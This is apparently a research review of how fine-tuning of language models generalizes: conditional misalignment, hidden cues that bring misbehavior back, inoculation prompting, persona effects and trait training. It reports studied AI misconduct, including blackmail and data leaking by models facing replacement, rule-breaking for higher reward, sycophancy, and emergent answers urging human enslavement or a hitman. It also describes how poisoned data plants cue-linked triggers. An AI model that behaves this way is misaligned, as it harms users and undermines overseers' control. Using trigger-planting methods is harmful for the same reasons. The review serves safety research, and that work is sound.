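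The production models fit this pattern too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on dilemmas similar to the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

A separate RL experiment made chat training slightly more like the tests. The original training tasks were mostly harmful requests with little or no other instruction. The researchers kept the user's requests the same, but added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task and made the standing instructions longer and more varied. Misbehavior in the tests then fell faster during training. The post's introduction calls the reduction substantial, while its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". Because the researchers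 made both changes together, the gain can't be attributed to the tool descriptions alone.

### Misbehavior that returns with a cue

If a dataset contains bad examples that the developer hasn't noticed, good examples may stop the model from misbehaving in general but not in situations that resemble the bad ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this in models prone to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training.

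Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, which has no maritime theme, matched the original model's.

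The cue can also be a format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful conversations and examples of insecure code, in which the model writes code with security flaws without telling the user. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when they added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling the model to write its answer as a piece of text inside Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate under the same prompt was still 22.3%, so replacing most of the insecure code with helpful conversations had little effect on misbehavior when the cue was present.

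Training on good data afterwards worked better. A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on the general questions and to 0.41% with the coding prompt. Some of the problem remained, since the original model never gave such answers under this prompt, but the rate is far too low to suggest that later training only hides a fault without weakening it.

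Dubiński and colleagues propose that a model can fit bad examples in two ways, by changing its behavior everywhere or by changing it only when certain features are present. Training on good examples without those features discourages the first change but not the second. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, "always give safe advice" and "give safe advice unless the topic is fish" agree on every safe recipe in the data, so those recipes can't teach the model which rule to follow for fish. Safe fish recipes could teach it the difference, but only a developer who knew that fish was the cue would think to add them.

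These experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, but the paper cites a larger reinforcement learning study from Anthropic with a similar result. After models had learned to exploit flaws in their coding tasks, safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misbehavior in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Inoculation prompting

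Inoculation prompting deliberately uses a model's ability to tie behavior to a cue. If useful training data also displays an unwanted trait, a developer can add to every example an instruction to show that trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. This can teach the model the useful behavior without most of the unwanted trait.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in all capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that instruction was removed, though still often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment greatly reduced broad misbehavior, but the models still learned the narrow behavior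 in the data, such as writing insecure code.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the training responses less surprising. If it already makes the model likely to write Spanish, the model's usual behavior has to change less to match the examples. In an experiment that supports this, they taught a model two invented facts, that a character called Alice writes in capitals and that one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation after this training but not before it, so the effect depends on what the model associates with an instruction. Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025), reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behavior before training, the less of that behavior remains afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without a training run for each.

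But the instruction can itself become a trigger for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The trained model behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers after harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor a version trained on secure code responded this way.

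In another test, they used 90 answers that match details of Adolf Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, a model trained on this data called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them did so at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many responses. With a differently worded inoculation, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona, so results for one instruction may not hold for another.

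Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. The first was to have the model write its own training responses, as it would in RL. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on a dataset of deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the original inoculation instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time when trained on its own responses and 21.6% when trained on another model's. After training on its own responses, similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misbehavior. In Qwen3-32B, however, the change did not reduce the problem.

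The second change added written reasoning to the training data. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on responses from a model that had reasoned first gave a rate of 6.3% under the original instruction, even after the researchers had cut the reasoning out. Keeping the reasoning in lowered the rate to 3.1%. In its reasoning, the model often explains that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the model being trained a harmless interpretation of what it is learning. Both changes bring SFT closer to Anthropic's RL training, in which inoculation reportedly cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The RL tests left out the inoculation instruction, so they don't rule out a remaining trigger.

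Replacing the instruction with something that users can't type might avoid this problem. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained a small set of added weights to produce the unwanted trait. They kept these weights attached but frozen while a second set learned from the mixed data, then discarded the first set. When they searched for triggers, they found fewer and weaker ones than inoculation prompting had left. The method also worked for traits that no instruction could bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it. However, the version that left the fewest triggers also kept less of the wanted trait. The averages across nine experiments are also too uncertain to show how much the method improves on the alternatives at keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one.

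Using an artificial word as the cue has had mixed results. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) attached the trait to a trained label and removed the trigger for cheating on coding tests in two of three models. But in a test of sycophancy, its models agreed with wrong answers more than models inoculated with ordinary text did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that English synonyms for its artificial word, or an instruction that negated it, often still caused misbehavior.

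Kutasov and colleagues instead trained on well-behaved responses that followed an instruction to be ruthless. They report that this reduced misbehavior more, because the instruction would normally have made the model behave worse. This data seems less likely to create a trigger, since it teaches the model to behave well despite bad instructions, whereas inoculation teaches it to associate them with bad behavior. But it requires good responses to train on, which developers who use inoculation often don't have.

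### A safety lesson learned on other tasks

Some fixes do reach tasks that look quite different from the training data. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on simulated tasks that it could complete honestly, but where breaking a stated rule earned a higher reward. In one kind of task, the model schedules computing jobs, and its instructions limit how many requests it may make to an outside service. Exceeding the limit lets it finish more work and earn a higher reward.

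Shen trained one version of the model with GRPO on the task reward alone, and another with 1 subtracted from the reward whenever the model had broken a rule at any point. Training used two kinds of resource task, this one and another about dividing a budget between periods. Shen then tested the model on a different kind of task, in which it had to publish a finished product with a valid test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changed the rules, so an old report or approval no longer counted even if the product was still correct.

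The version trained on the task reward alone completed 53.1% of the 64 attempts at this new work without breaking a rule, and the version trained with the penalty completed 89.1%. The original model had completed 67.2%, so some of this 36-point gap exists because training on the task reward alone lowered the rate. The penalty version's gain over the original model is about 22 points, which is still large. Both versions did all the required work, so the penalty version did not become safer by doing less.

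The table includes two other tests. The repair task is to fix software and publish honest evidence that it works. A "profitable violation" earns more than any honest approach could.

| Training task | Test | Original model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Changing evidence rules: safe completions | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Resources | Changing evidence rules and permissions: safe completions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
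| Repair | New budget tasks: profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Repair | New budget tasks: all violations | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |

Safety carried over much less from the repair task to the budget tasks. The version trained with the penalty broke rules exactly as often as the original model, and it committed only three fewer profitable violations in 62 attempts. It was safer than the version trained on task reward alone mostly because that training had made the model less safe. The model may have learned little from the penalty because, before training, it broke a rule in only 1 of 48 attempts at the repair task, compared with half of its attempts at the budget tasks.

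The safe completion rate also varied with how the work was described. Shen put the changing-evidence tasks in four settings, renaming the tools but keeping the same underlying steps and rules. The model with the penalty completed 42 of 48 attempts safely in a warehouse setting and 22 of 48 in a public-services setting. The original model completed 37 and 13 safely, so the penalty helped in both settings, but the public-services tasks were harder even without it.

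Each comparison uses one trained model of each type, so the results can't show how much the outcome would vary if Shen repeated the training. The smaller gains could be due to chance.

### Distance from the training data or the lesson itself

For a single training set, a prompt's distance from the training data predicts fairly well how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer will be. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took several models and datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and measured how far each model's internal activations on 822 other prompts were from its average on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closest drew the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

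Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best result, and both choices probably make the link look stronger. In three of the four datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness may account for some of the effect. A separate test avoided this problem by keeping the content the same and changing only the format. Bad advice rewritten as code-completion tasks caused much less misalignment in general conversation, and format changes of this kind reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that a coding prompt brought back misbehavior by making ordinary questions look more like the insecure code data.

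But some traits carry over further than others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to be sycophantic or to give unsafe advice on one topic, then tested them on others. They applied the probit transform to both rates, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and found that the results for each pair of topics lay close to a straight line:

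transformed rate on the new topic = *a* + *b* × transformed rate on the training topic

For sycophancy, the rates on the training topic and on new topics were nearly equal, so a model trained to flatter users about legal questions flattered them almost as much about finance or sports. Unsafe advice spread less to new topics. With invented values of *a* = −0.8 and *b* = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice in 90% of its responses on the training topic would give it in about 49% on a new topic. Stopping training early, when the rate on the training topic is 50%, would reduce the rate on the new topic to about 21%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so the trait spread less mainly because the models had learned it less strongly on the training topic.

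Which layers were trained also mattered for unsafe advice. For models trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, *b* was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The two traits involved partly different topics, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the difference between the traits is hard to explain by distance between topics alone.

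Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to have these faults, and removing a fault may generalize differently from adding one. Chen and colleagues' pinpoint tuning made models much firmer on factual questions but barely reduced their agreement with users' opinions in surveys. Sycophancy may therefore spread easily from one topic to another even if a fix for it works against only one kind of pressure. To call a new situation "close" to the training data or "far" from it, we have to decide whether the topic or the kind of pressure matters.

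The bound has the same limitation. Its divergence depends on the prompts and the class of possible rules, not on the example responses a developer chooses. Many rules can fit the training data equally well, and the bound covers the worst of them. The responses can determine which of those rules a model learns, especially if they include reasons that also apply elsewhere. For example, checking whether a permission is still valid helps with both resource limits and outdated approvals, which may be why Shen's penalty worked on tasks so unlike the training data.

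Good examples don't always have such a wide effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made behavior worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. Training on documents about well-behaved AI did not substantially change results in more realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from both documents and advice, and differences in the models, the documents or the later training could explain this.

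The advice experiment is the best evidence that what the responses teach can matter more than how closely the training prompts resemble the tests. Rewriting the responses to the same prompts reduced misbehavior from 19% to about 1%. Resemblance to the tests may also have played a part. When models were trained on responses written under a temporary instruction and not rewritten, misbehavior was about 3% if the prompts were dilemmas similar to the tests and 19% if they were users asking for advice. This comparison is loose because the dataset of similar dilemmas was about ten times larger and the instructions were different. A fairer comparison would use rewritten responses to 3 million tokens of those dilemmas and test the resulting model on both the original tests and the wider audit.

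## How training one behavior can change a model's whole character

When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the responses in their advice data but kept the prompts the same, the trained model misbehaved far less. One possible reason is that a response carries information about the kind of character who would give it, and training makes the model act more like that character everywhere. If so, training away one fault could change traits that never appear in the training examples.

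### Fine-tuning examples as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to earlier writers, in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to predict text by and about many different people. Take a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue it well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. A persona is a character with coherent traits that a model has learned to represent this way and can write as.

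A chat can be seen as a text with two characters, the user and the Assistant, in which the model writes the Assistant's part. Marks and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mainly refines the model's representation of the Assistant, using personas it has already learned. To predict the side effects of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a model trained to use outdated names for birds also began stating that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might have.

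When a developer trains away a fault, two fixes that look equally good can imply different things about the model's character. For example, a model trained to stop revealing confidential instructions could claim not to know them, or it could explain that it can't share them. Both responses protect the instructions, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues therefore predict that training the model to give that response would make it more willing to lie in general.

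Some evidence for this account comes from models' internal activity. Researchers have found features, or patterns in this activity, that respond strongly to human-written text showing sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm. Adding one of these features to a model's activations makes the Assistant show the same trait. This suggests that the model uses the same features to represent traits in the Assistant and in people described in its training text. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those created by fine-tuning, in which case researchers would find them disproportionately often.

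### How removing flattery could make a model unkind

Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence changes the probability of each explanation, shows how this might work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a flatterer, 9% to its being blunt but kind, and 1% to its being blunt and unkind. A developer then trains the model on frank criticism of users' work, which the flatterer would almost never write and the two blunt characters would write equally often. The flatterer's probability drops to nearly zero, while the other two keep their ratio of nine to one. The unkind character's probability therefore rises from 1% to about 10%, even though none of the criticism was unkind.

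The tone of the replies can change this ratio. If they are curt, the kind character might write each one with a probability of 40% and the unkind character with a probability of 60%. After *n* more replies, the odds in favor of the kind character are

9 × (0.4 / 0.6)ⁿ

If each reply also explains how to fix the problem, the kind character might write such a reply 60% of the time and the unkind one 30%. Each reply then doubles the odds in favor of the kind character. The table shows the probability that the Assistant is unkind.

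| Further examples | Curt replies | Replies that explain a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 46% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.01% |

Both sets of replies remove flattery, so they would score equally on a test for flattery and differ only on a test of kindness.

The example exaggerates the speed of the change because it treats every reply as independent evidence. Ten replies written in the same style provide less evidence about a character than ten unrelated ones. Fine-tuning adjusts weights to make the training responses more probable, and nobody has shown that this amounts to an exact Bayesian calculation. The result also depends on which characters the model assigns probability to, and how much, which a developer can't simply look up.

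### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the persona account is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. Its misaligned answers included claiming that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

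The researchers trained other models on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code given to users who had asked for it, perhaps for teaching. None of these models became misaligned in the same way. The requested code is the most informative comparison because the code is the same but no longer suggests that its author wants to harm the user. Betley and colleagues therefore propose that the intent implied by the training responses matters, as well as their content. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in the same way. A child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act, rather than learning to bully as a child praised for real bullying would.

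Even training on lists of numbers can make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. It produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on these sequences with the instruction removed. Training on sequences from a model that was given no instruction, or was told to be helpful, caused almost no misalignment.

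Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained. This model had no safety training to lose, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that narrow training causes emergent misalignment by damaging earlier safety training. The pretrained model's rate of misalignment was higher than that of the version trained to follow instructions, but this comparison is uncertain. The pretrained model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a web application, where it was hard to tell a misaligned answer from insecure code.

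Another possibility is that the model has learned to make mistakes and makes them everywhere. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared training on wrong advice with training on responses from a model told to be evil. Both sets covered health, careers and car maintenance. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the evil responses caused far more misalignment and barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Wrong advice lowered MMLU scores and caused almost no misalignment.

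Lost ability therefore can't explain the misalignment in this experiment. However, the evil responses were openly malicious, so the models may have carried over the malice they were shown instead of inferring a hidden character. The near-zero result for wrong advice is also unusual. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Differences in the data or scoring could explain the conflict.

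### Why the model learns more than the narrow lesson

Soligo and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, that a model trained to write insecure code learns to be malicious in general more easily than it learns that one behavior and changes nothing else. Li, Dai and colleagues note this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The narrow change is possible in principle, but it may be harder because the model must also learn to be malicious only when writing code. If pretraining has already taught the model to represent malicious people, a small change may be enough to make it act like one.

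In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found no strong example of a run that fitted the training data at least as well and stayed better aligned on other questions. They tried only some of the ways to train a model, so a narrow solution may still exist. Dubiński and colleagues' poisoned fish recipes show that a model can learn a condition when the training data includes good examples outside it, so that the model needs the condition to fit the data.

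The same preference for general changes might affect training meant to remove a misbehavior. Being a harsher critic could be easier to learn than withholding praise only from weak essays, in which case good essays would also lose praise they deserve. Examples that praise good work would then show the model where the new behavior should stop, as safe recipes did for food.

### Linking two behaviors through documents

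If insecure code and malice go together because of the text models are trained on in pretraining, then changing a model's training text should change which traits go together. Hahm and colleagues tested this. Besides Quanquer, who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity, they invented two other characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

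For each character, the researchers generated 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, and mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict this text, then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of a character's two behaviors.

The other behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and character. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck also told users to let their friendships drift away. The other behavior never appeared in models that were only trained on the documents or only given this fine-tuning. An ordinary safety test between the two stages would therefore not have detected it.

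Hahm and colleagues could also bring out the second behavior without fine-tuning for the first. Once a model had read the documents, they could instruct it to show the first behavior or steer its activations towards that behavior. Steering might have worked only because the directions for the two behaviors overlapped, so they removed the second behavior's direction from the first. The second behavior still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of responses, depending on the character.

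The table gives some of the other results.

| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| First behavior | Loves owls | Interested in quantum mechanics | Explains science like a rubber duck |
| Second behavior | Loves acacia trees | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages friendships |
| Second behavior after an instruction to show the first | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| First behavior after fine-tuning on the second | 100% | 97% | 0% |
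| Third behavior, linked only to the second, after fine-tuning on the first | 100% | 71% | 64% |

The link worked in both directions for Acaciawl and Quanquer but in only one for Ducky, probably because the answers discouraging friendship were in ordinary prose, so training on them also taught the model not to sound like a duck. A trait's place in a character may therefore matter less than what the training responses directly show.

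The links were also selective, since fine-tuning on a neighboring behavior produced the second behavior in at most 10% of responses. This evidence is weaker for Acaciawl, whose neighboring behaviors were a love of cats or eagles, because the training documents already gave the expected result. They stated that anyone whose favorite animal isn't an owl has no particular favorite tree. The documents for the other two characters contained no such rule about the neighboring behaviors, and their rates were similarly low.

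Links could also form a chain. For each character, the researchers added 1,000 documents that tied its second behavior to a third. Ducky's described an assistant that recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates to cause trouble between friends, without mentioning Ducky or rubber ducks. The researchers trained a model on the combined documents, then fine-tuned it only to explain science like a rubber duck. It recommended the whisky 64% of the time. A check of all 8,098 documents in the three combined datasets found none that described the first and third behaviors together.

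This result is hard to explain if fine-tuning only selects a ready-made character, because no character in the documents both talked like a duck and recommended whisky. The model seems to have combined two links into a new set of traits. A looser version of the persona account allows for this, since a model can infer one trait from another and a third from the second. Such chains of inference make side effects harder to trace, because a developer could read every document and still miss the connection.

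Hahm and colleagues found a way to keep training on one behavior from producing a second. They took a model already trained on the documents, trained it to make the second behavior less likely, and then fine-tuned it on the first. The model learned the first behavior as before, and the second never appeared for any of the three characters. The method required 1,000 examples of the behavior they wanted to prevent, so it helps only developers who already know which behavior to expect.

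The experiment shows that training on text can create links between traits, but not how often ordinary pretraining creates links this strong. Half of the text was about one odd character, and the documents presented the two behaviors as belonging together. In ordinary pretraining data, the evidence about any pair of traits would be much thinner and often contradictory.

### The same fine-tuning with different results

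Developers can also use documents to make fine-tuning generalize as they want. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing such a spec after pretraining and before fine-tuning.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other's attributed them to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the model expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy chose cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural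 questions.

Both copies received the same fine-tuning data, so that data can't explain the difference. The documents don't explain all of it either, because copies trained on them but not on cheese preferences showed the values less strongly. The conversations about cheese therefore helped to bring out values that those conversations never mentioned. This is what we would expect from the Bayesian example if the documents changed how likely each kind of character was to prefer cream cheese.

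The method also worked on a more serious problem. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested models as email agents in a company. The models discovered that they might be replaced and had a chance to do harm, such as leaking private data. The table shows average rates of misbehavior.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before these methods | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
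| Documents, then fine-tuning on good conversations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage of reading the documents first shrank with more fine-tuning. With enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost never misbehaved, whether or not it had read the documents.

The reasons in the documents mattered as well as the rules. When the spec contained only five rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding the same amount of text as more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. Explanations show why the Assistant acts as it does, as well as what it does, so fewer characters fit the description. Detailed rules also improved behavior overall, though, so the result doesn't show that reasons can replace them.

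These experiments are the best support for the persona account because they hold the fine-tuning fixed and change only what the model had learned beforehand. They don't show whether the model adopts a whole character or learns a few separate associations. Training on documents also does not always have such a large effect. OpenAI found that training on documents about well-behaved AI changed behavior little in its more realistic tests.

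### Sycophancy without broader misalignment

A model can become more sycophantic without becoming much more harmful or deceptive. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen families on sycophantic answers, then measured truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, willingness to lie, and misaligned answers to open-ended questions. The measures of misalignment rose by less than five percentage points. This suggests that training a model to have one fault does not always give it a generally bad character.

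This rules out the simplest version of the persona account, in which one bad trait brings in all the others. It is still consistent with a version in which each trait brings in only the traits that usually accompany it, because people who flatter others don't usually want to harm them. But this version can fit almost any result if researchers decide afterwards which traits belong together. To test it, they would have to write down the expected side effects before training.

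The result is mildly reassuring for someone who wants to remove sycophancy, because it suggests that the trait isn't strongly linked to malice in either direction. But the evidence is indirect, because Baek and colleagues trained their models to be more sycophantic, not less. They also didn't test kindness or willingness to accept good evidence, which are more likely than malice to change when a model becomes less agreeable.

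### Recovery and response length

If the persona account is right, good examples from one narrow area should be able to repair a misaligned model in others. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of training on good examples notably reduced emergent misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a reason to be careful with such results in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and it did not return during the second round of risky advice, so the repair appeared to be permanent.

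However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and training on risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent permanence of the repair had therefore depended on the difference in length, which had nothing to do with safety. The researchers saw similar trends with medical advice, but they tested only one model, mainly on financial advice.

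An earlier study had reported a sudden internal change at the moment a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues also looked for such a change, by measuring how sharply the added weights changed direction during training. The turns did not line up with changes in behavior, and similar turns appeared whether the model was getting better or worse. This counts against the idea that a model switches abruptly from one character to another.

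Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, and the model could still recover after they matched the lengths. But their results undermine the claim that a small repair is fast and lasting. Repairs for flattery could easily have the same problem because replies without praise are often shorter, so a comparison should use control examples of the same length.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment also shifts substantially with the choice of judge or cutoff, and that the usual measure doesn't separate emergent misalignment from a general loss of ability. The cutoff alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o's 20% and its control's near-zero rate, but it may affect the exact percentages.

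### Is there one evil persona?

Li, Dai and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data, and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They found that fine-tuned models give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. They also compared these models with an actual evil persona, which they produced in models without fine-tuning by instructing them to be evil or by including eight examples of evil answers in the prompt.

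On a broad set of prompts, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code, −0.08 for models told to be evil, and +0.43 for models shown evil examples. These results differ more than they should if fine-tuning simply turned on a general evil persona.

The averages hide large differences between models. Among models told to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, so individual models often showed a pattern, but it varied from model to model. An instruction to be evil also applies directly to every prompt, while a fine-tuned model's behavior depends on how broadly it generalizes from its training examples. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning and prompting produce different behavior, but it can't rule out that both use some of the same personas.

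A second test checked whether the models had a single direction for misalignment. In Olmo, the directions from training on bad medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04, so they were almost unrelated. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

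These results count against the idea that all harmful data strengthens the same internal persona. They also limit what we can conclude from the "toxic persona" feature that other researchers found in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Turning that feature up or down changed how often those models misbehaved, and the feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. It may be important for some models and datasets without being a general cause of misbehavior. Bad medical advice and insecure code could bring out different characters, perhaps a careless adviser and a hostile programmer, but nobody has identified such characters in these models.

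The effects of small changes in wording are also hard to explain by a model's character. Li, Dai and colleagues added a few random pieces of text to the end of each test question. In four fine-tuned models, the average harmfulness score for the same question then varied by 52 to 74 points on a scale of 100. A few meaningless letters would not change a person's character that much. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar effect, in which strange strings of text make a model comply with harmful requests. They suggest that the strings interfere with the model's ability to portray the Assistant. That may be right, but an account that treats every inconsistency as a failed portrayal would be very hard to disprove. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains.

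Distance from the training data does not explain other results. Betley and colleagues trained models on secure or insecure answers to parallel sets of coding requests. The requests were about equally far from the test questions, but only the insecure answers caused broad misalignment. In the cheese experiment, even the answers were identical, but the models learned different values because they had read different documents. Distance can help predict where a new trait will appear, but predicting which trait will appear also requires knowing what the model associates with the training responses.

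## Tests of whether trained good behavior spreads to other traits

Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many other ways, so training a model to behave well might also have wide effects. In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI published a large test of this idea. They used RL to reward fifteen good traits, then compared the trained model with a baseline on 53 evaluations not used in the training.

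### The traits and the training data

A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains: art and music, business, creative writing, education, engineering, games, health, law and governance, mathematics, AI research, national security, and science. The researchers steered it towards hard cases with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, where neither a refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough. A conversation about planning for risks might involve coming off a medication safely or installing a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response.

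The table lists the seven traits that the researchers also tested directly, with scores out of 1.

| Trait | What the model should do | Baseline | Trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Claim no more than the evidence supports | 0.371 | 0.542 |
| Metacognitive transparency | Show its assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction or shutdown and preserve oversight | 0.264 | 0.468 |
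| Downside-aware planning | Spot hazards early and prefer reversible steps | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protect the agency and safety of the weaker party | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Favor open criteria over prestige or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Universalizable fairness | Apply standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places | 0.532 | 0.764 |

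The other eight traits are helping without harming or degrading anyone, keeping future options open, reaching a goal without secretly breaking the rules, noticing what help a user can use, staying calm and firm in a conflict, giving useful help within tight limits, taking initiative in reversible steps, and exploring alternatives before settling on one.

Both models started from the same point and used the same amount of computation. The baseline was trained only on OpenAI's standard RL data, while the other model had 5% of that data replaced with the trait conversations. The model trained on the trait conversations averaged 0.607 on the seven traits, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The test conversations were new, but the training had covered all seven traits, so these gains are not spillover to other traits.

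### Results on the outside evaluations

The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of the 53 outside evaluations, which include tests of deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, the model did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three. The paper doesn't name those three, although they are its most direct evidence of interference. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, so they don't measure how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

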